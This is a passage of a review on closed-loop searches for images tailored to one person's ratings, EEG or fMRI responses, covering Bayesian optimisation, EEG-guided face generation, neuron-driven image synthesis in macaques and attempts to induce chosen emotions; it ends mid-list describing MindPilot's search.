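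The same study did run single-person chains, using speech. Each of 110 participants adjusted the pitch, speed and loudness pattern of two recorded sentences until they sounded angry, happy or sad. Each chain had 21 steps, made up of three passes through seven axes. The rated match to the intended emotion rose during the first pass and then levelled off. Those ratings came from 161 other people, so they show that one person's adjustments make sense to strangers. Showing that a chain captured something peculiar to the person who made it would require comparing that person's responses to their own results with their responses to other people's.

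### Searching for the single best image

Sampling helps show what someone's category looks like. An experimenter who wants one image that works can concentrate the trials on the most promising candidates. In an evolutionary search, the participant rates a batch of images, and the computer makes the next batch by mixing the codes of the highest-rated ones and adding random changes. 500 answers would cover about 22 rounds of the size that Reznik and colleagues used on networks, and the winning image would still need a held-out test.

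Bayesian optimisation usually needs fewer answers. After every rating, a statistical model predicts how the participant would rate each image not yet shown, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar images get similar ratings. If $y$ lists the ratings so far, measured from the rating expected in advance, the predicted rating $m$ (measured the same way) and its variance $v$ for an image $x$ are

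$$m(x)=k^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=k(x,x)-k^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k$$

Here $k$ lists how similar $x$ is to each image already rated, $K$ holds the similarities between the rated images, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise in a single rating. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also uses the formula for $m$ to guide its image generator.

Suppose Anna rates how much each of five images looks like a crab, from 1 to 5. The images lie at positions −2 to 2 along one axis, and the similarity of two images a distance $d$ apart is $e^{-d^2/2}$. Before any ratings, the model's prediction for every image is 3, with a standard deviation of 1. The model allows for an error of about 0.5 in a single rating, so $\lambda=0.25$. The search always shows the image whose predicted rating plus uncertainty is highest. Anna has already given a 2 to the image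 at −1 and a 4 to the image at 1.

| Position | After two ratings | After three ratings | After four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.47 + 0.84 = 3.31 | 2.43 + 0.84 = 3.27 | 2.45 + 0.84 = 3.29 |
| −1 | 2.22 + 0.45 = 2.67 | 2.24 + 0.45 = 2.69 | 2.23 + 0.45 = 2.68 |
| 0 | 3.00 + 0.68 = 3.68 | 3.22 + 0.67 = 3.89 | **3.05 + 0.64 = 3.69** |
| 1 | 3.78 + 0.45 = 4.23 | **3.58 + 0.43 = 4.01** | 3.33 + 0.33 = 3.66 |
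| 2 | **3.53 + 0.84 = 4.37** | 2.40 + 0.43 = 2.83 | 2.36 + 0.43 = 2.79 |

The search first shows Anna the image at 2. Its predicted rating is lower than that of the image at 1, but the prediction is much less certain. She gives it a 2, which also lowers the prediction for the neighbouring image at 1. The image at 1 still has the highest sum, so she sees it again and rates it 3 instead of 4. The model averages the two ratings, and the untested image at 0 now has the highest sum by a narrow margin.

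Ten axes with five positions each would give nearly 10 million images. The search can cover that many with a few hundred ratings only if ratings change smoothly from one image to the next. It can easily miss a sudden change, such as the point where a smudge starts to look like a claw.

### Faces that one person finds attractive

Brain responses can replace the ratings. In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record voltage on the scalps of 31 people as they watched a rapid series of generated faces. They looked for one kind of face at a time, such as smiling faces or faces with blond hair. Faces that matched the task produced a larger P300, a positive voltage that appears about a third of a second after something relevant.

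The researchers trained a classifier to recognise this signal using 80% of each person's responses, then applied it to the rest. They averaged the latent codes of the faces the classifier marked as relevant, and generated a new face from the average. Blond people vary in age, sex and expression, so averaging tends to cancel out those features and keep the blond hair.

One to three months later, participants saw the resulting faces mixed with controls, and neither they nor the laboratory assistant knew which were which. They selected 90% of the faces made from relevant responses, 2.5% of those made from irrelevant responses, and 42.3% of those made from shuffled responses. The shuffled responses act as a sham search, so 42.3% is the fairest baseline for the 90%. It is high because many faces are young or female by chance.

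In *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images*, Spapé, Davis and colleagues (2021) then tried to generate faces that a particular person would find attractive. According to the University of Helsinki, 30 volunteers looked at hundreds of generated portraits and paid attention to those they found attractive. The researchers used each person's EEG to generate new faces for that person and tested the faces in a double-blind comparison with matched controls. The new faces matched the participants' preferences with over 80% accuracy.

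The exact rates appear in a secondary account, 4k-soft's *Researchers taught an artificial neural network how to generate individually tailored attractive and unattractive faces*. Two months after the recording, participants saw 24 faces in two rows and clicked on the attractive ones. They chose 86.7% of the faces designed to attract them and 20% of those designed not to. These rates would match 26 and 6 out of 30 people if each person saw one face of each kind. In that case, the true success rate for the attractive faces could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

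The comparison with unattractive and neutral faces shows that the EEG contained information about attractiveness, but not how much of that information was personal. Williams and Garrido (2025) cite typical correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 between two people's social judgements of the same faces, and about 0.7 between one person's judgements on two occasions. If those figures applied here, about 30% of the variation in a single rating would be noise, and the rest would divide roughly equally between shared and private taste. They also cite a 2006 study by Hönekopp, which found that shared and private taste contribute about equally to judgements of attractiveness. A face made for one person might therefore also appeal to another. To measure the difference, a study would have to compare each person's responses to faces made for them with their responses to faces made for others.

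Kangassalo and colleagues simulated the feedback loop afterwards from recorded responses, and Spapé and colleagues generated the tailored faces after the recording session, so neither experiment was strictly a closed loop. One round of averaging was enough because many of the initial faces were already close to the target. Finding a rare image would take further rounds, with each new batch based on responses to the last.

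### Recovering a face that someone has in mind

The classifier in the 2020 experiment needed training examples for which the researchers knew the right answer. Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025), in *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (brain-computer interfaces), try to do without them. Their participants memorised a face and then watched other faces appear every half second. The computer received the EEG responses and the latent codes of the faces shown, but no information about which face the participant had in mind.

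Their algorithm, CURSOR, guesses a target face $h$ and calculates how far each face shown was from it in the latent space. It then trains a simple model to predict those distances from the EEG, and trains another after shuffling the responses. The score of the guess is

$$S(h)=\frac{\text{prediction error with shuffled responses}}{\text{prediction error with the true responses}}$$

If $h$ is the face in the participant's mind, the EEG should help predict the distances, and the score should rise above 1. The shuffling is needed because a guess far from all the faces shown makes the distances nearly equal, so any model could predict them well. An evolutionary search then looks for the highest-scoring guess. To make this practical, the researchers reduced the latent code from 512 numbers to 10 and the EEG response from 203 to 20.

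The researchers report that CURSOR can generate faces indistinguishable from the target, based on a separate test with 53 people. They simulated the search using 9,234 recorded responses from 29 people, about 318 each, who had memorised various targets. To obtain data for a single target, they kept the EEG responses but replaced each face with a new one that was as far from this target as the original face had been from its own. This assumes that a response depends only on how far a face is from the target, regardless of the direction of the difference or who is looking. The result supports the scoring method, but a live search with one participant would be a harder test.

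*Brain Supervised Image Editing* (Davis, 2022) used EEG responses from 30 people looking for features such as "old" or "smiling" to find directions for those features in a generator's latent space. Editing new faces along these directions worked about as well as using manual labels. A later search could use such directions as its axes.

### How a search goes wrong

A closed-loop search uses earlier answers to choose new images, so a few misleading answers early on can send it to the wrong region. Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise but uses trials that could have gone to new images. Drift in the person's standard is harder to deal with because it doesn't average out. Suppose Anna judges how crab-like an image is by comparing it with the last dozen. As the images become more crab-like, her standard rises and her ratings stay the same, so the search appears to have stalled. Showing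 some early images again late in the session would reveal the change. A Gaussian process can also give less weight to old ratings.

A search can get stuck at a local optimum, an image that is better than everything nearby but not the best available. Suppose Anna says "crab" to 10% of showings of a dog photograph, 5% when the dog has only claws or only a shell, and 60% when it has both. A slider method that changes one feature at a time will usually leave both out. Starting several searches from different points helps. Harrison and colleagues ran 50 chains in their study of pleasant chords, which form many separate peaks, but a single participant gives few answers to divide between chains.

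Fatigue makes these problems worse towards the end, when the search is comparing images that differ very little, so extra trials may add more noise than information. Catch trials can show when to stop for the day, though the participant may judge by a different standard when they return.

### Finding a preference is not causing an error

Even a search that works perfectly may not fool the person guiding it. She can't be wrong about which faces she finds attractive, and an image that matches the cat she has in mind is a picture of a cat. A search that rewards "crab" answers can also draw a crab, unless there is a limit on how much it can change the pixels.

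Seeing an S in pure noise is closer to an error, because no S is there. But noise gives people little evidence, so their expectations can decide the answer. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) asked 74 people whether moving dots hidden in visual noise showed a person walking. They told one group that a walker would appear on 75% of trials and the other group 25%, but both groups saw trials with a walker 50% of the time. The group told to expect more walkers said "yes" more often, especially at the highest noise level. An instruction can therefore produce false reports without any search for a special image. As with penalties for missed lights, more "yes" answers alone don't show that people saw more walkers.

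To look for a misperception, the experimenter has to change what the search rewards. One option is to start from a photograph of a dog, fix a pixel budget, and maximise

$$p_{\text{Anna}}(\text{crab}\mid x)-p_{\text{others}}(\text{crab}\mid x)$$

The second term stops the search from drawing a crab that everyone can see. It also requires other people to judge the candidates.

A guide model could make the search space small enough by computing ten perturbations of the photograph, $v_1$ to $v_{10}$, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to one another. Anna's answers would then determine only the weights $a_i$ in the mixture $\delta=\sum a_i v_i$. The L2 size of the mixture is $\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}$, which is easy to keep within the budget. None of the experiments described here tried this method. It would probably need perturbations as strong as those from robustified models, because if the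 effects were only a few percentage points, Anna's answers would carry too little information to set ten weights.

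## Can images be tailored to one person's brain responses?

Each time a person looks at a picture, a brain scan can measure the response in thousands of small blocks of tissue, whereas a button press gives only one measurement. Researchers have used these scans to model one person's visual brain, then used the model to find images that should activate a chosen region. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, tested such images on the people whose brains had been modelled. Images made with a person's own model raised responses in three face regions slightly more than images made with other people's models, but had no clear advantage in the region they were meant to activate.

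### From a picture to a predicted response

An encoding model predicts brain responses from a stimulus. Most have two parts. The first is a network already trained on photographs, which turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi_1(x),\dots,\phi_K(x)$, such as how strongly it detects a certain curve in a certain place. The second is a set of weights that turns the features into a predicted response:

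$$\hat y(x)=b+\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

To find the weights, researchers show someone many images $x_n$, record the response $y_n$ to each, and minimise

$$\sum_n\big(y_n-\hat y(x_n)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a model with thousands of features could fit the noise in the recordings. Studies of people mostly use functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly, through the changes in blood oxygen that follow it. It gives one value per voxel, a block of tissue about 2 millimetres across, and researchers often average the values across a region.

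The search then keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. To get recognisable pictures, Gu and colleagues adjusted the latent code $z$ of an image generator $G$:

$$z^{*}=\underset{z}{\arg\max}\ \Big[\hat y\big(G(z)\big)-\eta\,R(z)\Big]$$

Here $R(z)$ penalises unusual codes, which tend to give distorted pictures, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The generator and the encoding model are both networks, so the search can follow the gradient of the predicted response.

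The winning image scores highest partly because the brain responds strongly to it and partly because the model overestimates that response, so researchers have to measure the real brain's response. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, calls this whole procedure a closed-loop experiment. The search is not closed-loop, though, if researchers use the responses only to fit the model and nothing that happens during the test changes the next image.

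### What worked in monkeys

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used this approach on recording sites in V4, an intermediate visual area of the macaque brain. They report pushing single sites beyond the activity that natural images produce. They also report controlling several sites independently, though not yet perfectly, even when those sites responded to the same part of the picture.

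In the same year, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a neuron's responses, rather than an encoding model, to guide a true closed-loop search (*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*). They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. Each experiment began with 40 random textures, each shown for a tenth of a second. The computer kept the codes of the ten images that made the neuron fire most, added 30 new codes made by mixing and altering earlier ones, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds, or up to 10,000 images in one to three hours.

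The response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural reference images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of these. One site that responded more strongly to natural images responded most to photographs of a person who visited the animals daily in a mask and gown. The search produced an image for that site that looked somewhat like this person.

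These effects on individual brains are strong, but the experimenters had electrodes inside the skull and took a new measurement several times a second. Gu and colleagues judged that adjusting images during a human scan would be difficult. Instead, they scanned people first, fitted the models afterwards, and then brought the same people back.

### Six people and their own face images

Gu and colleagues started with the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. They fitted encoding models to each of the eight and averaged the predictions to make a group model. They then recruited six new participants.

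The first session tested the group model on three target regions: FFA1 (part of the fusiform face area), which responds strongly to faces, a region that responds to bodies, and one that responds to written words. For each region, participants saw the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response from a set of 72,000 and 40 with an average predicted response, plus the same numbers of synthetic images. In all three regions, the images with high predictions produced higher responses than those with average predictions. Synthetic images did about as well as photographs for faces and bodies but worse for words. The generator couldn't produce legible text and mostly drew things that usually carry text, such as bottles and watches.

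People still differed a good deal in their responses to the same images. Correlations between two participants' responses ranged from 0 to 0.35, and were usually lower than the correlation between one person's responses on two viewings, so a personalised model could potentially do better.

To build one without another 30 sessions per person, Gu and colleagues combined the eight existing models. For a participant such as Anna, the prediction is

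$$\hat y_{\text{Anna}}(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{8}a_i\,\hat y_i(x)$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of the model for person $i$ in the dataset. Only nine numbers per region need fitting, and 384 images from the first session were enough for that. If every $a_i$ is 1/8 and $b$ is zero, the result is the group model. The economy has a price, because this model can capture that Anna's face region behaves more like person 3's than person 5's, but it misses any preference that no mixture of the eight contains.

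The second session covered only FFA1. Each participant saw 128 images, of which 64 came from their own model, 40 from the other participants' models and 24 from the group model. Half of the 128 were photographs and half were synthetic. The table gives the estimated advantage of images from a person's own model in five face regions, listed in the order in which the brain is thought to process faces. Bold marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

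| Region | Own vs group, synthetic | Own vs others', synthetic | Own vs group, photographs | Own vs others', photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| FFA1 (the target) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| FFA2 | 0.08 | **0.11** | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Medial temporal face area | **0.21** | **0.18** | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.12 | **0.13** | **−0.14** | −0.06 |

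In the last three regions, images tailored to a participant outperformed images tailored to other people, but only when the images were synthetic. This is close to a proper own-versus-other comparison, because each person's images also served as the comparison images for someone else.

The evidence for personalisation is weak in the target region, FFA1, where a person's own synthetic images had no advantage over the group's, and their small advantage over other people's could easily be chance ($p=0.44$). In the later regions, a person's own synthetic images clearly did better than the group's only in the medial temporal area. Gu and colleagues also describe the advantage over the group's images in the anterior temporal area as significant, but its corrected $p$-value was 0.058. With photographs, personalisation never helped, and the group's photographs did better in the anterior temporal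 area.

Gu and colleagues suggest that people's brains respond similarly to the layout of a face and differ more at later stages, such as recognising who it is. This is plausible, but a follow-up test for a steady increase from early to late regions was not significant ($p\approx0.10$). The estimates for FFA1 and FFA2 against other people's images, 0.07 and 0.11, are also too close to show that tailoring worked in one region but not the other.

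The effects are also small. If the responses were standardised as in the first session, the units are standard deviations of the response to a single image. An advantage of 0.11 to 0.18 would then mean that a randomly chosen image tailored to Anna produces a larger response in her than one tailored to somebody else about 53% to 55% of the time. Scanner noise accounts for some of this weakness, so the difference in her brain may be larger than the measured one. Better models might also increase the effect, since the participants whose responses the group model predicted more accurately in the first session showed larger differences between the high and average images. Gu and colleagues caution that their analysis didn't allow for variation among the images within each set, so the result may not carry over to new images made in the same way.

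### NeuroVolve

The same laboratory released *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues) in December 2025. It adjusts the 12,288 numbers that a vision-language model uses to describe an image, rather than a generator's code, and then turns the result into a picture with a diffusion model, so it doesn't have to compute gradients through the generator at every step. The target can also combine brain regions. A search for a high response in the face area and a low response in an area that responds most to places produced faces against plain backgrounds.

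Chen and colleagues made personalised images for the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each person and each of six brain regions, they ran 1,000 searches from the same 1,000 photographs and kept the 50 results with the highest predicted response. In all six regions, images made for one person resembled one another more than they resembled images made for other people. For the face area, two people's images often showed young children, a third's showed adult faces with bright graphics, and a fourth's showed groups of adults.

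None of the eight went back into the scanner to look at these images. The best 50 were chosen using predicted responses from a second encoding model, which had played no part in the search and used a different network for its features. This guards against images that exploit quirks of the first network. But both models learned from the same person's scans, so if noise in those scans made someone's face area appear to respond more strongly to children, both models could contain the same error.

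Chen and colleagues also checked whether people whose brains responded most strongly to similar photographs got similar synthetic images. When they ranked the photographs by measured responses, the correlation was 0.58 for the face area and 0.22 over all six regions, and only the first was statistically significant. The face-area result supports real individual differences there, although the measured responses came from the same scans used to fit the models. A stricter check would be to fit two models to separate halves of one person's scans. If the resulting images differed as much as those of two people, the apparent individual differences would be mostly noise.

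The experiment that did use a scanner was not personalised. It targeted the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, had already synthesised images to activate encoding models of it. Chen and colleagues averaged the eight people's models and chose 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero. They made two altered versions of each photograph, one to raise the predicted response and one to lower it. For comparison, they also chose the 65 photographs with the highest predicted responses and the 65 with the lowest from a set of 72,000. Six new participants saw all 325 images twice.

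| Comparison of amygdala responses | Result | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs chosen to raise it vs neutral photographs | Higher | 0.00000005 |
| Synthetic images made to raise it vs neutral photographs | Higher | 0.000008 |
| Synthetic images made to raise it vs photographs chosen to raise it | No clear difference | 0.87 |
| Photographs chosen to lower it vs neutral photographs | Lower | 0.002 |
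| Synthetic images made to lower it vs neutral photographs | No clear difference | 0.088 |
| Synthetic images made to lower it vs photographs chosen to lower it | No clear difference | 0.74 |

The search turned neutral images into ones that raised the amygdala's response in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. But ranking a large collection of photographs by the same encoding model's predictions could have worked as well. Chen and colleagues stopped each search at 95% of its predicted change to keep the images varied, which may have slightly reduced the effect. They suggest that models fitted to more data from a single person might do better than a population average.

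Lowering a response seems harder than raising it, at least with synthetic images. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes searches for the images that excite a neuron least, and focuses on neurons that give graded responses to most pictures. If a neuron is silent for nearly every picture, such a search has little response to lower.

### Steering neurons with small changes

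Both human studies produced new pictures or heavily altered ones, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. If a picture of a child activates Anna's face area, she has correctly seen a child and hasn't been fooled. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, a 2025 macaque study by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, is closer to an adversarial attack because it adds a faint pattern to an ordinary photograph.

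On the first day, the experimenters recorded from about ten sites in a monkey's IT cortex while it viewed more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted an encoding model to those sites, using features from a robustified network, and computed perturbations for new photographs. The next day they tested the perturbed photographs on the same sites.

The aim was to move the whole group of sites in a chosen direction, for example to raise one site and leave the others alone. Let $f(x)$ list the predicted responses of $n$ sites, and let $\hat u$ be the chosen direction, a list of $n$ numbers with length 1. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the responses by $\Delta=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$, and this change splits into an intended effect and a side effect:

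$$\text{intended}=\Delta\cdot\hat u,\qquad \text{side effect}=\frac{\big\|\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\big\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The search makes the first as large as possible while keeping the second under a set limit. To raise the response at only one of seven sites, $\hat u$ has a 1 for that site and a 0 for each of the others, and the side effect is the typical change at those other six.

The intended effect averaged 2.7 times the standard deviation of responses to natural images, and was about two and a half times as large as the side effect. Responses to natural photographs span roughly four standard deviations in total. One site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the original photographs averaged 514 times a second for the altered ones. The method worked nearly as well when the monkeys saw rapid sequences of crops from one scene, which imitate how eyes move around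 a picture.

The model had predicted more, about 4 to 10 standard deviations depending on the direction. In a simulation with an artificial monkey built from the same network, the fitting step alone cut the ratio of intended effects to side effects to a fifth of what the model predicted, even with far more data than anyone could record. Personalised models of people are fitted to much less data. Gu and colleagues had a few hundred scanner responses per person, compared with more than 20,000 electrode recordings here.

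The model also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photograph, so each photograph would need its own search for one. Attempts to lower activity had weaker effects, as in the amygdala experiment.

The perturbations looked nearly imperceptible to the experimenters, who didn't test this on other viewers. The search optimises a formula that limits side effects on neurons but not changes to pixels. The experimenters left the question of whether the monkeys saw anything different to future work.

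### Why a larger response is not a chosen percept

Even if a search could set the response of Anna's face area to any value, that wouldn't determine what she sees, because many images give the same value. A small change $\delta$ to an image alters a predicted response $\hat y$ by about $\nabla\hat y\cdot\delta$, so any small change at right angles to the gradient leaves the response almost the same. A photograph of 150,528 values has 150,527 independent directions at right angles to the gradient. Matching the responses of 10,000 voxels at once would still leave at least 140,528 such directions.

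Different images can also strongly excite the same real neuron. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers found the most exciting image for each neuron and a varied set of images that also excited it strongly. Control images that were closer to the most exciting one, pixel by pixel, drove the neuron only 55% as strongly as the varied set. When Ponce and colleagues repeated their search with the same neuron on different days, they got similar but not identical pictures.

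The amygdala experiment gives a human example. Chen and colleagues detected no difference in the amygdala's response between the photographs and the synthetic images chosen to raise the response, but they found differences in 78 of the 378 brain regions they compared. The amygdala response alone therefore couldn't have shown which kind of picture the participant was looking at.

Averaging over a region loses further information. Suppose half of the neurons in Anna's face area respond more strongly to children's faces and the other half to adults' faces. A child's face might drive the two halves to 10 and 2 units, and an adult's face to 2 and 10. The average is 6 both times, so a search that only raises the average would not favour either face, even if it was meant to make Anna see a child.

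It is also risky to reason backwards from an active region to an experience. Say the face area responds strongly to 90% of pictures with a face and 10% of pictures without one, and that 5% of the pictures Anna sees contain a face. The chance that a strong response came from a face is then

$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.95}\approx32\%$$

The rates are invented, and even the true rates may not hold for an optimised image, because they describe ordinary pictures and the search picks an image for the response it is expected to produce. If some odd texture activates the face area without looking like a face, a search with enough freedom may find it.

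In the macaque experiment, some perturbations pushed neurons well beyond their natural range, yet the pictures looked almost unchanged to the experimenters. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. If they are right, a large change in the brain's response can leave a person's experience nearly the same. But the earlier experiments with robustified models showed that faint patterns can also change which animal people report, so we can't tell from the size of the neural change whether a person's perception will change.

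To find out what someone sees in a picture, an experimenter has to ask them. Participants in both human studies had to press a button when a picture repeated. Their responses show that they were paying attention, but not what they saw. A method that uses a brain model to make Anna see a crab in a photograph of a dog would have to pass the same free-naming test as any other method.

We also can't tell from a higher amygdala response whether a participant felt fear, pleasure or very little, because most of the synthetic images that raised it showed faces with strong expressions, including broad smiles.

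## Can a chosen emotion be produced in a particular person?

Psychologists routinely produce emotions in the laboratory by showing people pictures chosen by other people's average ratings. This works on most viewers without any knowledge of the individual. Li and colleagues' system, MindPilot, instead chooses images using each person's own ratings. Over ten steps, the average pleasantness rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report no comparison sequence for this task, so the rise may have nothing to do with tailoring.

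### Pictures chosen by average rating

Two widely used picture collections are the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), with 1,195 pictures, and the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS), with 900. Both include average ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a picture is) and arousal (how calm or stirred up it makes people feel). The OASIS ratings come from 822 people, according to *Subjective ratings of emotive stimuli predict the impact of the COVID-19 quarantine*.

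*Core components of emotional impulsivity* gives an example of how researchers use these ratings. They rescaled the averages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then selected pictures that scored above 0.9 for arousal and either above 1 or below −1 for valence. This gave them 290 emotional pictures from the two collections combined, selected by the same thresholds regardless of who would view them.

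This simple method has large effects. Participants in *Still feeling it* rated unpleasant pictures 2.5 on average, neutral ones 4.8 and pleasant ones 6.5 on the nine-point IAPS scale. In *Effect of emotional valence on episodic memory stages*, the gap between pleasant and unpleasant pictures was 4.45 points. *Replacing the Classics?* reports the same order for both collections, although people found the unpleasant pictures somewhat worse in OASIS than in IAPS.

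People agree less about arousal than about pleasantness. In *Still feeling it*, the standard deviations were 0.75 to 0.88 points for pleasantness and 1.5 to 1.75 for arousal. If these figures describe differences between participants, one person's pleasantness rating for the pleasant pictures would almost always be higher than another person's for the unpleasant ones. But one person's arousal rating for the unpleasant pictures would be higher than another person's for the neutral ones only about 82% of the time.

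People rate the same image differently, but only the part of this variation that comes from the interaction between person and picture is useful for tailoring. *Emotional Overshadowing* reports considerable differences between people's ratings of the same image, large enough that the researchers used each participant's own ratings in their analysis. Those differences include chance variation, differences in how people use the scale, and differences between groups. In *Validation of the open biological negative image set for a Portuguese population*, women rated unpleasant images as more unpleasant than men did, and the researchers warn that ratings from students may not apply to older adults.

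To estimate roughly what tailoring could add, suppose that ten pictures are equally pleasant on average, and that people's lasting reactions to each one vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 point. Showing each person their true favourite would then gain about 1.5 points over showing everyone the same picture. If the experimenter has only one rating per picture from each person, with an error of 1 point, the expected gain falls to about 1.1 points. By comparison, choosing pleasant rather than unpleasant pictures by their average ratings gains about 4 points.

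### What each measure of emotion can miss

Ratings are the most direct evidence of what someone feels, but they are the easiest to distort. Researchers therefore often add bodily measures, which have their own limitations.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The person's own rating or description | Feelings the person can't describe or won't admit to |
| Skin conductance | Activity of the sweat glands, usually on the hand | Whether the feeling is pleasant |
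| Heart rate | How fast the heart beats | Whether emotion, movement or effort caused a change |
| Facial muscles | Electrical activity in the muscles used for frowning and smiling | Feelings that don't reach the face, and smiles that are only polite |
| Brain activity | Blood oxygen or voltage on the scalp | Which feeling accompanies the activity |

Researchers who measure emotion from brain activity still need people's own reports to learn what the activity means. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* notes that the amygdala and the insula are involved in fear and disgust, but that activity there is neither necessary nor sufficient for feeling either emotion. More complex patterns across many regions may be better indicators of emotion. *Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation* concludes that such patterns seem valid for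 tracking changes within one person, but that it remains unclear whether they can explain differences between people.

The length of a measurement also matters. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* reports that studies of bodily responses have used measurement periods from half a second to five minutes. A brief jump in heart rate could stand out in a short measurement but disappear in the average of a long one.

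### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

If fear always produced one combination of bodily changes and anger another, an experimenter could check whether a search had produced the intended emotion without asking the participant. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with a meta-analysis of 202 studies that measured changes controlled by the autonomic nervous system, such as those in heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, while adults experienced emotions in the laboratory.

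The researchers compared two hypotheses. The fingerprint hypothesis is that every instance of anger shares a pattern that distinguishes it from fear or sadness. The population hypothesis is that the body prepares for whatever the situation requires, so it will change differently in someone who shouts in anger than in someone who freezes.

Emotions changed the body. On average, the bodily measure increased in 59.4% of the combinations of emotion and measure. But the pattern of effects did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and correcting for unpublished results made the effects smaller. Results also varied between studies of the same emotion. For 54% of the average effects, sampling error left at least 30% of the variation between studies unexplained. The method used to produce the emotion, such as films or imagination, explained little of this variation.

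As an example, the table shows the effects on heart rate that Siegel and colleagues list for four of the studies: Levenson, Ekman and Friesen (1990), Levenson, Ekman, Heider and Friesen (1992), Labouvie-Vief and colleagues (2003), and Lee and Lang (2009). Zero means no change, and a dash means no figure is listed.

| Study | Participants | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Happiness | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
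| Levenson and colleagues, 1990 | 41 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Levenson and colleagues, 1992 | 46 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Labouvie-Vief and colleagues, 2003 | 113 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 | – |
| Lee and Lang, 2009 | 80 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 | – |

These four studies are illustrations, not a representative sample. In the first three, heart rate rose more in anger, fear and sadness than in happiness, so emotions may well differ on average. But happiness in the 1990 study raised heart rate more than anger did in any of the other three, so it is hard to tell from a given rise which emotion caused it. Skin conductance was no better a guide in the 1990 study, rising more in happiness (0.42) than in fear (0.33) or anger (0.23).

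One reply from supporters of distinct patterns is that laboratory methods, such as showing people still pictures, are too weak to bring out the patterns that strong emotions produce in real life. If so, it would also be hard to produce strong emotions with pictures. Another position, which *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the prototype view, allows considerable variation around a typical pattern for each emotion. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* sets out the functionalist view that emotions evolved as coordinated reactions to threats and opportunities, each with its own pattern.

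Earlier reviews also seem to conflict with the meta-analysis. Kreibig's review of 134 studies, summarised in *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, found that anger changed several measures in the same direction in most studies, including raising heart rate. Both results can be right, because anger can typically raise heart rate even if other emotions do too. In 2011, Lench, Flores and Bench claimed that their meta-analysis supported discrete emotions, and Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013) replied in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*. Three of the four people who wrote that reply also worked on the 2018 meta-analysis, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading proponent of the theory that the 2018 results favour.

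There is a similar dispute about the brain. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes a meta-analysis in which every area activated by one emotion was also activated by at least one other.

For an experimenter interested only in Anna, it would be enough if her own body reacted to fear in one consistent way and to anger in another, even if other people's bodies reacted differently. The meta-analysis compared averages from different studies, so it can't rule this out. But if the population hypothesis is right, a model trained on Anna's reactions to frightening pictures may fail when something else frightens her.

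### How MindPilot chooses images

MindPilot can use any score that measures how close an image comes to the goal. In the main version, a network turns the EEG response to each image into a list of features, and the score is the similarity between those features and a target list. In the emotion task, the score was the participant's rating.

The basic search works with a fixed collection of images, which all start with the same small score $S$:

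1. The computer draws a few images and obtains a score $r_i$ for each.
2. For the best ones, it moves the stored score towards the new result: $S'_i=(1-\alpha)S_i+\alpha r_i$.
3. It passes a little of this gain to similar images, as judged by CLIP.
4. It draws the next images with probabilities proportional to $e^{S}$.

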